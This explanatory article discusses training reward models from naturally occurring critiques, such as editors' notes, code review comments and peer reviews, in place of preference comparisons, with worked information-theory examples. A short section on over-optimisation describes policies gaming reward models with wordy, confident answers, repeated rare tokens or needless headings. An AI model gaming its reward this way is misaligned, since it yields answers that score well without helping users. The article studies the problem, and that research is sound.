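# Learning Reward Signals from Naturally Occurring Human Critiques Instead of Preference Comparisons

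## Reward models, preference comparisons and critiques

A reward model scores or ranks another model's outputs to provide a target for training that model. Developers of language models usually build one from preference comparisons, in which a person sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one without giving a reason. But people also criticise work every day for their own purposes, and they do give reasons. Editors annotate drafts, programmers comment on colleagues' code, scientists referee papers, customers review what they bought, and users tell chatbots what they got wrong. Some researchers now ask whether such criticism could supply the reward instead.

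### How a policy learns from a reward model

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. It can then continue a passage but does not reliably answer a question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three further steps. Developers train the model on examples of good answers so that it behaves like an assistant. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they apply reinforcement learning, a family of methods that make an output more or less likely according to the reward it receives. Researchers call the model trained in this last step the policy.

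Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give an example of a preference comparison. A student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One candidate reply offers a courteous apology and a new date. The other begins "Just say you were busy and didn't have time." The annotator prefers the apology, and the reward model learns from many such choices to score similar replies higher.

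During training, the policy receives a prompt and generates one or more answers. The reward model takes the prompt and each answer as input and returns a numerical score. An optimiser then adjusts the policy's parameters to make the tokens of high-scoring answers more probable and those of low-scoring answers less probable. This cycle repeats with new prompts, often for thousands of batches. Nobody reads the answers during this process, because the reward model has learned from a fixed set of human judgements how to score new answers.

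Most developers also hold the policy close to where it started. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its main title with Lambert's book, write the quantity the policy maximises as

average of r(x, y) − τ × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

Here x is the prompt, y the answer and r the reward model's score. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's output probabilities have drifted from those of the starting model, and is zero when the two are identical. τ controls how strongly this drift is penalized. Without the penalty, the policy may drift towards answers that exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

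Some tasks need no learned reward. Lambert gives the example of summing all primes below 20, where a program compares the policy's answer with 77 and assigns a reward of 1 or 0. Similarly, a function that computes Fibonacci numbers can be checked with unit tests. He contrasts these with a request to explain opportunity cost, where clarity, completeness and helpfulness all matter and no program can check any of them. He also prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one from GPT-4o, and asks which is better. That question has no answer key, so the reward has to come from people's opinions.

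The training loop needs a number, but annotators are asked to choose between answers, partly because choosing is easier. Liu and colleagues point out that people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, adds that comparisons are often more reliable than numerical scores. Two annotators who think an answer is equally good may give it different scores, such as seven and five out of ten.

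### What a comparison fixes, and what it leaves open

Getting from choices back to scores takes an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each answer has a hidden reward r, and

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by modeling an inconsistent judge, who perceives each answer's reward plus a random error and picks the answer with the higher total. The formula follows exactly if the errors are independent and have the standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve).

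If answer A has a reward of 2 and answer B a reward of 1, the gap is 1. The model then predicts that people choose A about 73% of the time, since 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) is about 0.73. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

Training reverses this calculation by estimating the scores from recorded choices. The loss for each choice is −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B, and the gradient on the scores is almost three times as large for the unexpected choice of B. Over many choices, the scores settle where the predicted percentages match the observed ones as closely as possible.

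Adding 10 to both rewards gives A 12 and B 11, but the gap is still 1 and the prediction is still 73%. The same is true of any constant, even one that varies between prompts, because annotators only compare answers to the same prompt. Comparisons therefore determine the differences between rewards but not their absolute level. Zeng and colleagues note that in general no unique reward function fits the data best unless the reward of a reference answer is fixed first. *From Approximation to Emergence* concludes that a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device". A high score does not mean an answer is good, and Lambert observes that the chosen answer in a pair may just be the less incorrect one.

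The missing level does not harm training, because adding a constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt raises every policy's average reward by the same amount and leaves the best policy unchanged. The level does matter for judging whether an answer is good enough to send, or whether a model does worse on legal questions than on recipes.

The fitted gap between two answers measures how consistently people choose one over the other, which need not match how much better it is. If nearly everyone prefers A because B contains a spelling mistake, the gap will be large even though the fault is small. Annotators often grade the strength of their preferences, but developers commonly discard the grades. Meta used them to train the reward model for Llama 2, but Lambert reports that it dropped them for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

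A preference comparison doesn't record why someone preferred a response. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered Jacob Zuma, while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking the latest sources. The person preferred the second answer, and may have done so because of the correct name, the note of caution or the length. A reward model can't identify the reason from this label alone, so it has to infer it from other comparisons in which these features vary separately, whereas one written sentence from the person could have explained the choice.

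### What counts as a critique

A critique is free text describing what is good or bad about a particular piece of work, and sometimes how to fix it. A critic of the curt reply to the professor might write, "Rude, and it gives no new date for the assignment." Here the critic names two faults and implies a fix for one of them.

A star rating of the same reply, say two out of five, shows how good the rater thought it was, which a comparison does not, but it doesn't show why. An upvote conveys even less, since it has no degrees, and a missing upvote may mean dislike or just that nobody read the reply. An edit fixes the text but may not explain the fix, so a learner must infer the fault from the change. A rubric states criteria, but its author writes them to cover any answer to the prompt, usually before seeing one. Lambert reprints a rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for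 a museum exhibit. It requires exactly five, each from a different culture and period. A critic reading a particular list can object to something no rubric writer foresaw, such as two of the artefacts being famous forgeries.

In practice, these signals often occur together. A product review combines a star rating with a critique, and an editor's marginal comment tends to accompany an edit.

### Two tests for "naturally occurring"

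Social scientists have long argued over which of their data would exist without them. *The Softness of Hard Data* (Stokoe, Antaki and colleagues, 2026) restates what the psychologist Jonathan Potter named the "dead social scientist test", which asks whether an interaction would have gone ahead if the researcher had died on the way to work. A recorded counselling session passes this test, and an interview fails it.

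A critique is naturally occurring if it passes two tests. The writer must have had a purpose other than producing data, and no researcher may have chosen the item being criticised or the question put to the writer. The first test matters because someone paid to criticise will find something to say whether or not anything bothered them. The second is needed because someone given a text picked by a researcher may know and care little about it. A critique that fails either test, and that a person wrote on request for training or research, is an elicited critique.

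Both tests concern the moment of writing. Researchers still decide afterwards which archives to collect and what to filter out. For related reasons, Potter and his co-author Chloe Shaw speak of "naturalistic" rather than "natural" data, according to Rutgers' *Dean Potter Publishes Chapter in New Book*.

A code review comment counts as a naturally occurring critique because the reviewer writes it to keep a fault out of a shared program, and a colleague's submission determines what gets reviewed. It still counts when an employer pays for the reviewer's time, since the employer is paying for better code.

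**An annotator's written reason for a choice** fails both tests, even when the annotator is an expert and the reason is excellent. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset contains many such critiques.

**A user telling a chatbot it is wrong** counts as a naturally occurring critique, with some complications. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, describe such remarks as "spontaneous unsolicited feedback". The user wants a better answer and isn't thinking about a dataset. But the conversations they studied came from websites where researchers had made language models available for the public to try, so the researchers chose the models, though not the questions or answers. Also, not all such feedback is a critique. Don-Yehiya and colleagues distinguish between users who say what was wrong, users who only say "That's incorrect", and users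 who rephrase the request and try again. The bare objection is a minimal critique, while the rephrased request shows dissatisfaction without criticizing the answer.

**Reddit upvotes** pass both tests but are not critiques. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset contains 385,000 preferences inferred from votes on answers in 18 Reddit forums, according to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026). One comment counts as preferred to another if it appeared later and still reached a higher score, so an early comment can't win merely because it had longer to gather votes. *WorldPM* (2025) builds pairs in a similar way from net votes on StackExchange, Reddit and Quora. These naturally occurring comparisons show that moving from paid comparisons to found critiques changes both the source of the judgement and its form. An experiment that changes only one of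 them provides little evidence about the other.

A critique written by an AI "expert" is not naturally occurring. When a researcher prompts a language model to respond as a veteran editor, the researcher chooses the text, the question and the persona, and the prompt does not give the model an editor's purpose or responsibility for a manuscript. Such critiques are cheap and can be useful. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, for example, a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human feedback is noisy but has little bias, while synthetic feedback has little noise and more bias. Averaging over more data removes noise but not bias. An automatic reviewer that a company runs on its own code is harder to classify, because its comments would exist without any researcher but do not express a person's judgement. Data scraped from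 a code repository can mix these comments with human ones unless someone separates them.

### Reward models that write, and the limits of any learned reward

The most common design, the scalar reward model, has no obvious place for a critique. It is a language model whose word-predicting output layer has been replaced with a small component that turns the model's internal representation of an answer into one number. It is trained on choices between answers, using the Bradley–Terry loss.

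A generative reward model writes a critique before giving its verdict. In *EnGRICH* (2026), the model reads two answers, writes a comparative critique and names the better answer. In *IRPM* (2026), it reads one answer, writes a critique and gives a score. Such models can be trained without human critiques. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) notes that developers typically train them on binary preference labels alone, with an outcome reward for reaching the right verdict. With two answers to choose from, a guess is right half the time, so a model can receive the full reward despite writing a worthless critique. The paper therefore adds a process reward for the quality of the critique itself, measured by its similarity to a human-written one. Both this paper and *EnGRICH* rely on elicited critiques and assume that only a small part of the data will have them, because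 they are expensive. Avoiding that expense is a large part of the appeal of using critiques that people have already written for free.

Any learned reward only approximates what people want, and reinforcement learning is good at exploiting the differences. Over-optimisation occurs when training raises the reward model's score while real quality falls. Lambert mentions policies that learn wordy, confident answers which score well without helping anyone, and others that repeat rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model favours them. This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on fresh examples of the same task, because an over-optimised policy earns higher scores from the reward model on fresh prompts too.

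A 2022 experiment at Anthropic, which Lambert reproduces, showed this divergence. The researchers split their preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half, then trained a policy against one model and used the other only to check it. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second. Because both models had learned from the same kind of data, the check could not catch errors that the two halves shared, so if anything it understates the problem.

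Critiques might make the reward model a more faithful proxy for what people want. Lambert suggests tuning models on users' reactions, such as angry messages, as a possible remedy for over-optimisation. But he also warns that a more specific reward risks making training less stable, because the optimiser has more detail to exploit. For example, if a reward model learns from reviewers to reward "clear structure", the policy may learn to add headings even where they don't help.

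### The case for critiques

The argument for replacing comparisons with naturally occurring critiques rests on four premises:

1. Critiques carry more information than comparisons about what makes a piece of work good or bad.
2. The people who write them are a suitable source for judgements that will shape a model used by everyone else.
3. Someone can extract that information from free text, reliably and at scale.
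4. Training on it produces better models than training on comparisons does.

The premises can fail separately. A furious one-star review may be rich in detail but come from a customer whose complaints almost nobody shares. A referee's objection may be sound but depend so heavily on the paper it addresses that no program can turn it into a reward. A reward model that predicts human judgements better may still hold up worse once a policy optimises against it, so the claim about training needs its own experiments. Many of the experiments so far use critiques from paid annotators or other models. They can support the claims about information, extraction and training, but they leave open whether people who criticise unprompted are the right people to learn from.

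## How much a comparison or a critique can reveal about a reward

The first premise, that critiques carry more information than comparisons, depends on how much a learner can infer about the reward from each. A 300-word critique takes up about 14,000 bits as plain text, while a choice between A and B takes up one. But most of those 14,000 bits describe the story under review or reflect the critic's habits of phrasing, and are of little use for training a reward model.

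### Counting bits

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. A learner facing eight equally likely possibilities has 3 bits of uncertainty, because three yes-or-no answers, each halving the field, would settle the matter. The mutual information between a piece of feedback and the reward is the average amount by which the feedback reduces the learner's uncertainty:

I(reward; feedback) = H(reward) − H(reward | feedback)

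H(reward) is the uncertainty beforehand, and H(reward | feedback) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards.

A comparison has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit of information, however long the texts are and however carefully someone reads them. It carries a full bit only if both outcomes were equally likely beforehand and the annotator makes no mistakes. Allowing ties raises the maximum to 1.58 bits, and a seven-point preference scale raises it to 2.8. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024), a paper on robot learning, criticizes comparisons for requiring people to watch two robot movements to provide one bit, and proposes showing them one movement and asking for a comment.

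Suppose an editor judges stories by only one of eight features: plot, pacing, dialogue, character, setting, style, originality or grammar. The learner starts by assigning each feature equal probability. It then shows the editor two stories, the first better on four features and the second better on the other four. If the editor never makes a mistake, the choice narrows the eight candidates to four, which gives the learner 1 bit of information.

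If the editor picks the wrong story 10% of the time, each choice provides about 0.53 bits. The missing 0.47 bits are the uncertainty about whether the choice was a mistake, −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9. The learner therefore needs at least six comparisons to gather 3 bits, instead of three.

If the editor instead critiques a single story and always names the feature that matters, one critique gives all 3 bits.

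A less reliable editor might name the right feature half the time and otherwise pick one of the eight at random. After one such critique, the named feature has a probability of 56.25% (a half, plus an eighth of the other half) and each of the other seven has 6.25%. That leaves 2.22 bits of uncertainty, so the critique provided about 0.78 bits of information. This editor errs far more often than the one choosing between stories but conveys more, because a critique can single out one of eight features, while a choice can only distinguish between two groups of four.

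If an editor mentions grammar in every critique, regardless of the story or what the editor cares about, the critiques give the learner 0 bits about the reward because the learner could have predicted them. This is true no matter how many critiques the editor writes or how long they are.

Turning a critique into a score for the work discards some of the critique's information. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one critic who finds an answer correct but repetitive and another who finds an answer concise but full of typing errors. Both critiques might become a reward of 0.8. In the editor's case, a verdict of "good" or "bad" on a story that is strong on four features gives at most 1 bit, while the named feature gave 3. A reward model can still output a single number, because once it has learned that the editor cares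 about plot, it can express this by scoring every new story on plot alone. The information is lost when each critique is reduced to a number before the model has learned from it.

### Noise, bias and critics' habits

The editor who errs at random becomes reliable over many critiques. In sixteen critiques, the editor names the right feature nine times on average and each of the others once. Repetition helps because the errors are independent and spread across different features. It helps less with, for example, product reviewers who repeat what they read in earlier reviews.

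The grammar editor shows that bias doesn't average out, but that example is extreme because the critiques carry no information at all. Another editor might bring up grammar 60% of the time out of habit and otherwise name the feature that really matters. If that feature is plot, a hundred critiques will contain about sixty complaints about grammar and forty about plot. A learner that ranks features by how often they are criticized will wrongly put grammar first, and more critiques will increase its confidence in that ranking.

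Yet these critiques are informative to a learner that knows about the habit, because it can discount the grammar complaints and infer the answer from the rest. Each critique gives that learner about 1.07 bits, more than a critique from the randomly erring editor would. Mutual information measures what a learner could extract if it knew how the critic behaves. A learner that doesn't know this may extract less or form a false belief. It can't easily find out from the critiques, because an editor who cares about both features, and somewhat more about grammar, would produce the same sixty-forty split.

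Comparisons have the same weakness. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models annotators who have limited attention for each pair. In this model, the log-odds of choosing one answer equal the true difference in reward multiplied by the annotator's attention to it, plus a default tendency such as a liking for familiar formats. (If p is the probability of choosing the answer, the log-odds are log(p/(1 − p)).) Choices alone can't separate these three quantities, no matter how many are collected.

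If annotators split evenly between two essays, the essays may be equally good, or one may contain an invented citation that hardly anyone checked. Xing calls the first pair "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden". The Bradley–Terry model treats both as a small gap in reward. If nobody checks the citation and nothing else sways the annotators, each choice is a coin toss, with one bit of uncertainty and no information about the reward. When attention is low but not zero, the information in each choice grows with the square of attention, so halving attention means collecting about four times as many choices to get the same information.

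Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. In one of Xing's examples, the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. At one setting, people choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time, because C's fault is easiest to notice next to B. The majority is right on every pair, but a Bradley–Terry model that weights the three pairs equally ranks B first. Its scores can't match all three percentages, because if A is slightly better than B and B is much better than C, then A must also be much better than C. In the closest fit, B's wide margin over C lifts its score above A's.

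Xing looked for inconsistencies of this kind in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people choose between the answers of two language models. Across 32 models and 15,001 votes, 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds was cyclic, meaning that no set of scores could reproduce it. Chance alone would produce 2.5% on average. The excess is unlikely to be due to chance but is small, amounting to about 0.001 bits per comparison after allowing for noise. Xing acknowledges that it may come from pooling different people and prompts. A shared liking for familiar formats could do more harm, because it fits the Bradley–Terry model perfectly and so produces no cycles to detect.

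Critiques still miss errors that people didn't check for, such as a made-up citation. But a critic who writes "the second source doesn't exist" has shown that they checked, which a choice between two responses never shows.

### Asking people which feature mattered

Two experiments tested something close to the eight-feature example with real people, although both used elicited answers. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, taught a simulated car its passenger's preferred driving style. The reward combined seven features, including speed, distance from other cars and position in the lane. People watched two drives, chose one, and in one condition also named the feature most responsible for their choice.

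Ten students answered twenty queries of each kind, and the researchers learned one reward from the plain comparisons and another from the comparisons with reasons. When the students compared drives produced by the two rewards on ten new roads, they preferred the drive from the reward learned with reasons 74% of the time. The sample was small, and part of the gain may come from easier questions, because the algorithm that asked for reasons tended to select pairs that differed on only a few features. In simulations, the advantage shrank as the named features became less reliable, and disappeared when simulated users named features at random.

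Basu and colleagues also let simulated users answer "I don't know" when no feature stood out. In the case they report, this option raised the learner's probability for nearly correct rewards from about 0.6 to 0.8. Making people give a reason when they have none adds noise, which is an argument for learning from critics who write only when something bothers them.

In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) also inferred preferences from what people leave out. If someone prefers one mushroom over another for its colour and doesn't mention weight, the learner assumes that weight didn't matter. It then swaps the two mushrooms' weights, keeps the preference the same, and adds the result to its data as a new comparison. If the person mentions only one of six features, a single answer can yield up to 31 extra comparisons.

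The researchers combined this with questions about which mushroom was better on each feature. The combination learned accurate rewards from fewer examples than ordinary comparisons did, and it also did better than either addition alone. The advantage was largest when only one of the six features mattered, which is the situation most like the editor's. The advantage also appeared on a flight-booking task with eight features, where people had described their preferences in their own words and GPT-4 identified the features they meant.

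In a study with 36 people, comparing options and describing the important features did not take significantly longer than comparing options alone, though with twelve people per group the study could have detected only a large difference. The researchers gave participants the reward function and trained them to calculate scores from it, so they could find the right feature by looking at the function. An editor has no such function to consult and may be wrong about why a story failed.

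It is also harder to interpret what a critique leaves out when it wasn't written to train a reward. An editor who objects to the plot and doesn't mention grammar may have found the grammar good, and would have complained about bad grammar. Swapping in the other story's bad grammar and keeping the preference would then create a false comparison. Peng and colleagues limit this risk by swapping only values that appear in the pair being compared, but they still assume that an unmentioned feature played no part in the choice.

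*Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales* (Just, Jin and colleagues, 2024) analyses mathematically how much information a written reason gives a learner about which of two answers someone preferred, once the learner has seen the prompt and both answers. The reason helps most when it strongly predicts the choice and the answers alone would mislead the learner. It adds nothing if it doesn't predict the choice. But this is information about a preference label, which can never exceed one bit, while the editor's 3 bits are about the standard behind all of the editor's choices. The paper's analysis of how much data reasons save even assumes that a reason contains little beyond the label. It therefore leaves out the main attraction of a critique, its ability to help predict choices between quite different stories.

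### Learning from text when the reward is hidden

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, ask when a learner can maximise a reward it never sees. In each round, the learner takes an action, such as submitting a story, and receives a comment in words but is not told what reward the action earned. The researchers measure success by regret, the total reward lost by not taking the best action every time.

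The learner starts with a set of hypotheses about the task, each a text complete enough to determine both the rewards and the comments. One hypothesis might include the sentence "The editor cares only about pacing." The learner must be able to compute the reward each hypothesis assigns to an action, which in practice might mean querying a language model. It can start without information about how the critic turns standards into comments.

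It does need a **hypothesis verifier**, which takes an action, the comment on it and a hypothesis, and returns a penalty between 0 and 1 for how badly they fit together. The comment "the middle drags" fits the hypothesis that pacing matters and counts against the hypothesis that only grammar matters. Like a unit test, the verifier rules out hypotheses that the comments contradict, but it doesn't prove that a hypothesis is true. It also doesn't judge whether the story is good.

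The third requirement is **unbiased feedback**. Individual comments can be wrong, but for every action, the true hypothesis must fit the comments at least as well on average as any rival. Suppose the verifier applies a penalty whenever the named feature differs from the hypothesis. Feedback from the randomly erring editor then meets the requirement, because the right feature still comes up more often than any other. Feedback from the editor with the grammar habit fails it when plot matters, since the grammar hypothesis fits sixty of the hundred comments and the true one fits forty. A verifier that corrected for the habit could fix this, but whoever built it would have to know about the habit.

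Xu and colleagues measure the difficulty of a task by its **transfer eluder dimension**. This is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which, at each action, two hypotheses can both fit the comments on all the earlier actions and still disagree noticeably about the current action's reward. Roughly, it is the number of times the learner can be in real doubt about a reward after reading all the comments so far. The dimension is small when the comments are informative and infinite when they are random text, which never resolves the doubt. The name comes from the eluder dimension, an older measure for learners that see the reward.

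Their clearest example is a problem whose solution has L steps, with |S| candidates for each step. Only a completely correct solution earns a reward. The difficulty depends on the feedback the learner gets after each attempt. O(·) means "up to a constant factor", and the figures in brackets assume five steps with ten candidates each.

- **Whether the whole solution is right: O(|S|^L) (100,000).** A failed attempt rules out only itself, so the learner may have to try every combination.
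- **Where the first error is: O(|S|L) (50).** An error at step three confirms steps one and two and eliminates one candidate for step three. The learner can solve the steps in order, with at most about ten attempts for each.
- **How to correct the first error: O(L) (5).** Each comment supplies a correct step, and the number of candidates no longer matters.
- **The full solution: O(1) (1).** The learner copies it.

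The largest drop comes from learning where the error is, before anyone suggests a fix. Hearing "wrong at step three" instead of just "wrong" lets the learner keep its correct steps and work on one step at a time. Comments like this are common in code review, where reviewers usually attach an objection to a particular line.

More generally, Xu and colleagues prove that if the comments let the verifier tell apart any two hypotheses that assign different rewards, learning from text is no harder by this measure than learning from the reward itself. The proof doesn't cover vague or irrelevant comments.

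They also give an algorithm, HELiX, which keeps every hypothesis that fits the comments so far. If one action is best under all of these hypotheses, HELiX takes it. Otherwise, it acts on the hypothesis with the highest predicted reward and learns from the result. Under the three assumptions, its regret after T rounds grows no faster than about T^(3/4), so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Halving the bound on this average takes about sixteen times as many rounds.

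Xu and colleagues point out that the transfer eluder dimension is not a lower bound on difficulty. If every comment states the best action but reveals nothing about the rewards of the others, the dimension can be infinite even though the learner succeeds on its second attempt. Researchers also cannot calculate the dimension directly when a language model interprets the comments. So although the reasoning-steps example proves that informative text can make learning exponentially faster, it gives no estimate of the speed-up from a real archive of critiques.

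### Which assumptions real critics break

Xu and colleagues tested HELiX with Claude 3.5 Sonnet playing Battleship and Minesweeper, where it beat a simpler method that considers one hypothesis at a time. To check the assumption of unbiased feedback, they reviewed ten games of Battleship by hand and found the true hypothesis still among the candidates at about 96% of steps. But the feedback came from the game, so this result may not carry over to critiques from people, who can be mistaken, tactful or in a bad mood.

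People who criticise for their own purposes tend to have habits. They may mention whatever is easiest to put into words, or whatever they are known for noticing. Xu and colleagues show that random errors in the verifier do little harm, whereas a systematic error adds a loss in every round. In their guarantee, this extra loss grows with the square root of the systematic error, so removing three-quarters of that error only halves the loss, and collecting more critiques doesn't reduce it.

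The critics in an archive also don't all value the same things, so no single hypothesis is true of them all. If half care only about plot and the other half only about style, no hypothesis naming one feature fits everyone, and a learner might conclude that everyone cares about both when nobody does. Comparisons pooled from many annotators have this problem too, but whoever commissions them can show everyone the same pair and see who disagrees, while critics in an archive have often read different works.

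A learner working from an archive also cannot choose its next action. HELiX depends on trying the action that looks most promising under its remaining hypotheses and getting a comment on that attempt. Archived critiques concern other people's stories, whose faults may differ from the policy's. Notes on beginners' spelling, for example, would be of little use to a language model that already spells correctly. Complaints to chatbots are closer to what the theory assumes, since they concern a model's own answers.

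The verifier is another weak point. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) says that language conveys a large amount of information per evaluation, but calls capturing it in a reward model "a challenging inverse learning problem", made harder by imprecise speech and cultural differences in how people use words. Luo and colleagues give the example "I'm not sure, maybe try again?", which fits almost any hypothesis about what the user wanted. Many critiques also describe problems that have no first wrong step. A complaint that a novel feels cold may concern every page, and making one chapter warmer may spoil the next.

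### What a choice shows about trade-offs

Only one feature matters in the eight-feature example, which favours critiques. When several matter, the learner also needs to know how much of one is worth giving up for another, and comparisons are good at revealing this.

Suppose an editor's reward is a weighted sum of plot and style. Story A is 2 points better on plot, and story B is 3 points better on style. If the editor chooses A, a point of plot is worth at least 1.5 points of style. If B's lead on style grows to 5 points and the editor switches to B, a point of plot is worth at most 2.5 points of style. Together, the two choices narrow the value of a point of plot to between 1.5 and 2.5 points of style.

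The same editor might instead write "the style is flat" about A and "the plot sags" about B. Both critiques are accurate and compatible with any positive weights, so they don't show which story is better. A critic can list a single story's faults without deciding which matters more, but someone choosing between two stories has to decide, which places both on one scale. A reward model needs that scale because during training it must rank answers that have different faults.

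Scoring each feature separately doesn't solve this. Xu and colleagues note that separate scores for several objectives may not show how to combine those objectives into a single utility. If a policy's new draft scores higher on plot but lower on style, the scores show both changes but not whether the draft improved overall.

Critics sometimes state trade-offs. An editor may write "I'd forgive the prose if the ending worked", which compares two features, or a referee may separate major objections from minor ones. Such remarks can express an exchange rate in one sentence, but only if the critic thinks to include them. A comparison reveals a trade-off whenever each item is better than the other in some way that matters.

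Comparisons also measure trade-offs imperfectly. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations* points out that they don't convey precisely how strong a preference is, and so favour a policy that usually does slightly better over one with a higher average. If B loses to A by 1 point nine times out of ten and wins by 20 points the tenth time, B is better by 1.1 points on average, but people choose A in 90% of cases. A critique of the tenth case could convey how much better B was. In *A Guide to Measuring and Interpreting Attribute Importance*, which discusses surveys that ask people to choose between medical treatments, Gonzalez (2019) warns that the measured importance of an attribute also varies with how researchers elicit the preferences and the context of the questions.

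Basu and colleagues and Peng and colleagues both kept the comparison, which showed which option people preferred overall, and added a reason that helped explain the choice. Many naturally occurring critiques come with an overall judgement, such as a star rating or a recommendation to reject. These judgements can supply some of the missing scale if different critics mean roughly the same thing by three stars.

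## What editors, code reviewers, peer reviewers and customers put into words

People who criticise work for their own purposes write down only what serves those purposes. An editor trying to improve a novel has no reason to explain how it compares with other novels, though training a reward model would require that comparison.

### Editors' notes

An editor writes to the author, usually in private, to improve a text before readers see it. Some notes go in the margin beside a sentence, while broader ones about plot or structure go in a covering letter. *AnchoredAI* (2025), a study of AI comments on drafts, reviews earlier research on margin notes. Comments that aren't linked to a passage risk being vague or misread, and classroom studies found that linked comments sped up peer review and improved the writing.

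Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Help Me Write a Story*, count praise, criticism and suggestions as feedback on fiction. They ask whether feedback is specific to the story, whether following it would help, whether it identifies the biggest problem and whether any praise is appropriate. They evaluated AI-written feedback on very short stories, so their results don't describe how human editors give feedback. The models' suggestions were mostly correct but often missed the biggest problem.

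Suppose an editor writes beside the third paragraph of a story, "We already know she's leaving. Cut this and go straight to the station." A reward model could learn from this that the paragraph repeats what readers already know, that the repetition slows the story, and that cutting the paragraph would fix the problem. The comment doesn't show whether the story is any good, how much the cut would improve it, or whether the editor would object to repetition in a ballad.

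A revised draft shows how the author responded to an editor's note. If the note asked for a paragraph to be cut and the author cut it, the two drafts form a rough comparison, with the note as the reason for preferring the second. But the author may have made many other changes at the same time, or followed bad advice to please the editor.

### Code review comments

A code reviewer comments on a colleague's proposed change to a shared program, both to improve the change and to decide whether to accept it. *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews* (Bosu, Greiler and Bird, 2015) describes this process at Microsoft. The reviewer attaches a comment to specific lines, the change's author replies or submits a new version, and the cycle repeats until enough reviewers sign off. The software keeps every version, along with a label for each discussion, such as "Resolved" or "Won't Fix". Elsewhere, the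 record may end with the author abandoning the change.

Code review records let researchers check what happened after a comment. Bosu and colleagues asked seven developers to rate comments on their own code, then labelled several hundred more themselves. When a later version changed the code within one line of a comment, the comment was useful 88% of the time. Using this and other signs, they classified 65.5% of about 1.5 million comments from five Microsoft projects as useful.

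Finding defects is the main motive for code review, but *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (Bird and Bacchelli, 2013) found that reviews are less about defects than developers expect. A study cited in *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Fine-Grained Review Comment Classification* (2025) found that about 75% of review comments concern how easy the code is to maintain and 25% concern what it does. *What Makes a Code Review Useful to OpenDev Developers?* (Turzo and Bosu, 2023) classified 2,500 comments from an open-source project. A third concerned documentation and 13.6% were questions. Only 0.5% reported missing or wrongly implemented functions, and another 6% reported errors in logic and validation.

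Developers disagree about which comments help. The Microsoft developers saw little use in questions that reviewers asked just to understand the code, whereas 160 OpenDev developers rated questions 4 out of 5 on average.

A code reviewer might comment on line 42, "This crashes if the list is empty. Check the length first." From this, a reward model could infer what the fault is, when it occurs and how to fix it, and a programmer could confirm all three with a test. The comment doesn't show how often the list is empty, whether the other lines are sound or whether the program needed the change at all.

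Other comments are harder to use. *DeepCRCEval* (2024) gives the examples "Why this?" and "used a few times throughout this file". The second is of little use to a model that receives only one function, so anyone collecting such comments has to keep the surrounding code too.

### Peer reviews

A referee writes for the authors, who want to improve their paper, and for an editor or area chair, who decides whether to accept it. (An area chair oversees the reviews of a group of papers at a conference.) *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists the stages as review, rebuttal (the authors' reply), discussion, meta-review (the area chair's summary), decision and revision. OpenReview, a website that many machine-learning conferences use, publishes much of this exchange along with the referees' scores.

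The decision to accept or reject a paper is an imperfect label for its quality. Jung, Pyeon and Heo (2025), in *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, found that earlier submission and prompt, substantive replies to referees were both associated with a much higher chance of acceptance, though submitting earlier has no obvious bearing on whether the science is right.

Referees say less than code reviewers about where a fault lies. *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) found that, on average, a review at the conferences it studied makes 11 main points and four or five requests, but contains only two or three explicit links to a section, figure or line. This is partly due to software. *Automatically Annotating Articles Towards Opening and Reusing Transparent Peer Reviews* (2018) points out that submission systems store a review as one block of text, which loses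 any links the referee made to passages of the paper.

For *DISAPERE* (Kennard, O'Gorman et al., 2021), graduate students labelled every sentence in 506 reviews from ICLR, a machine-learning conference. About 33% of the sentences gave a judgement, 20% made a request and 9% stated a fact. Another 28% organised the review, mostly as headings or summaries of the paper. A reward model trained on whole reviews is therefore trained partly on summaries.

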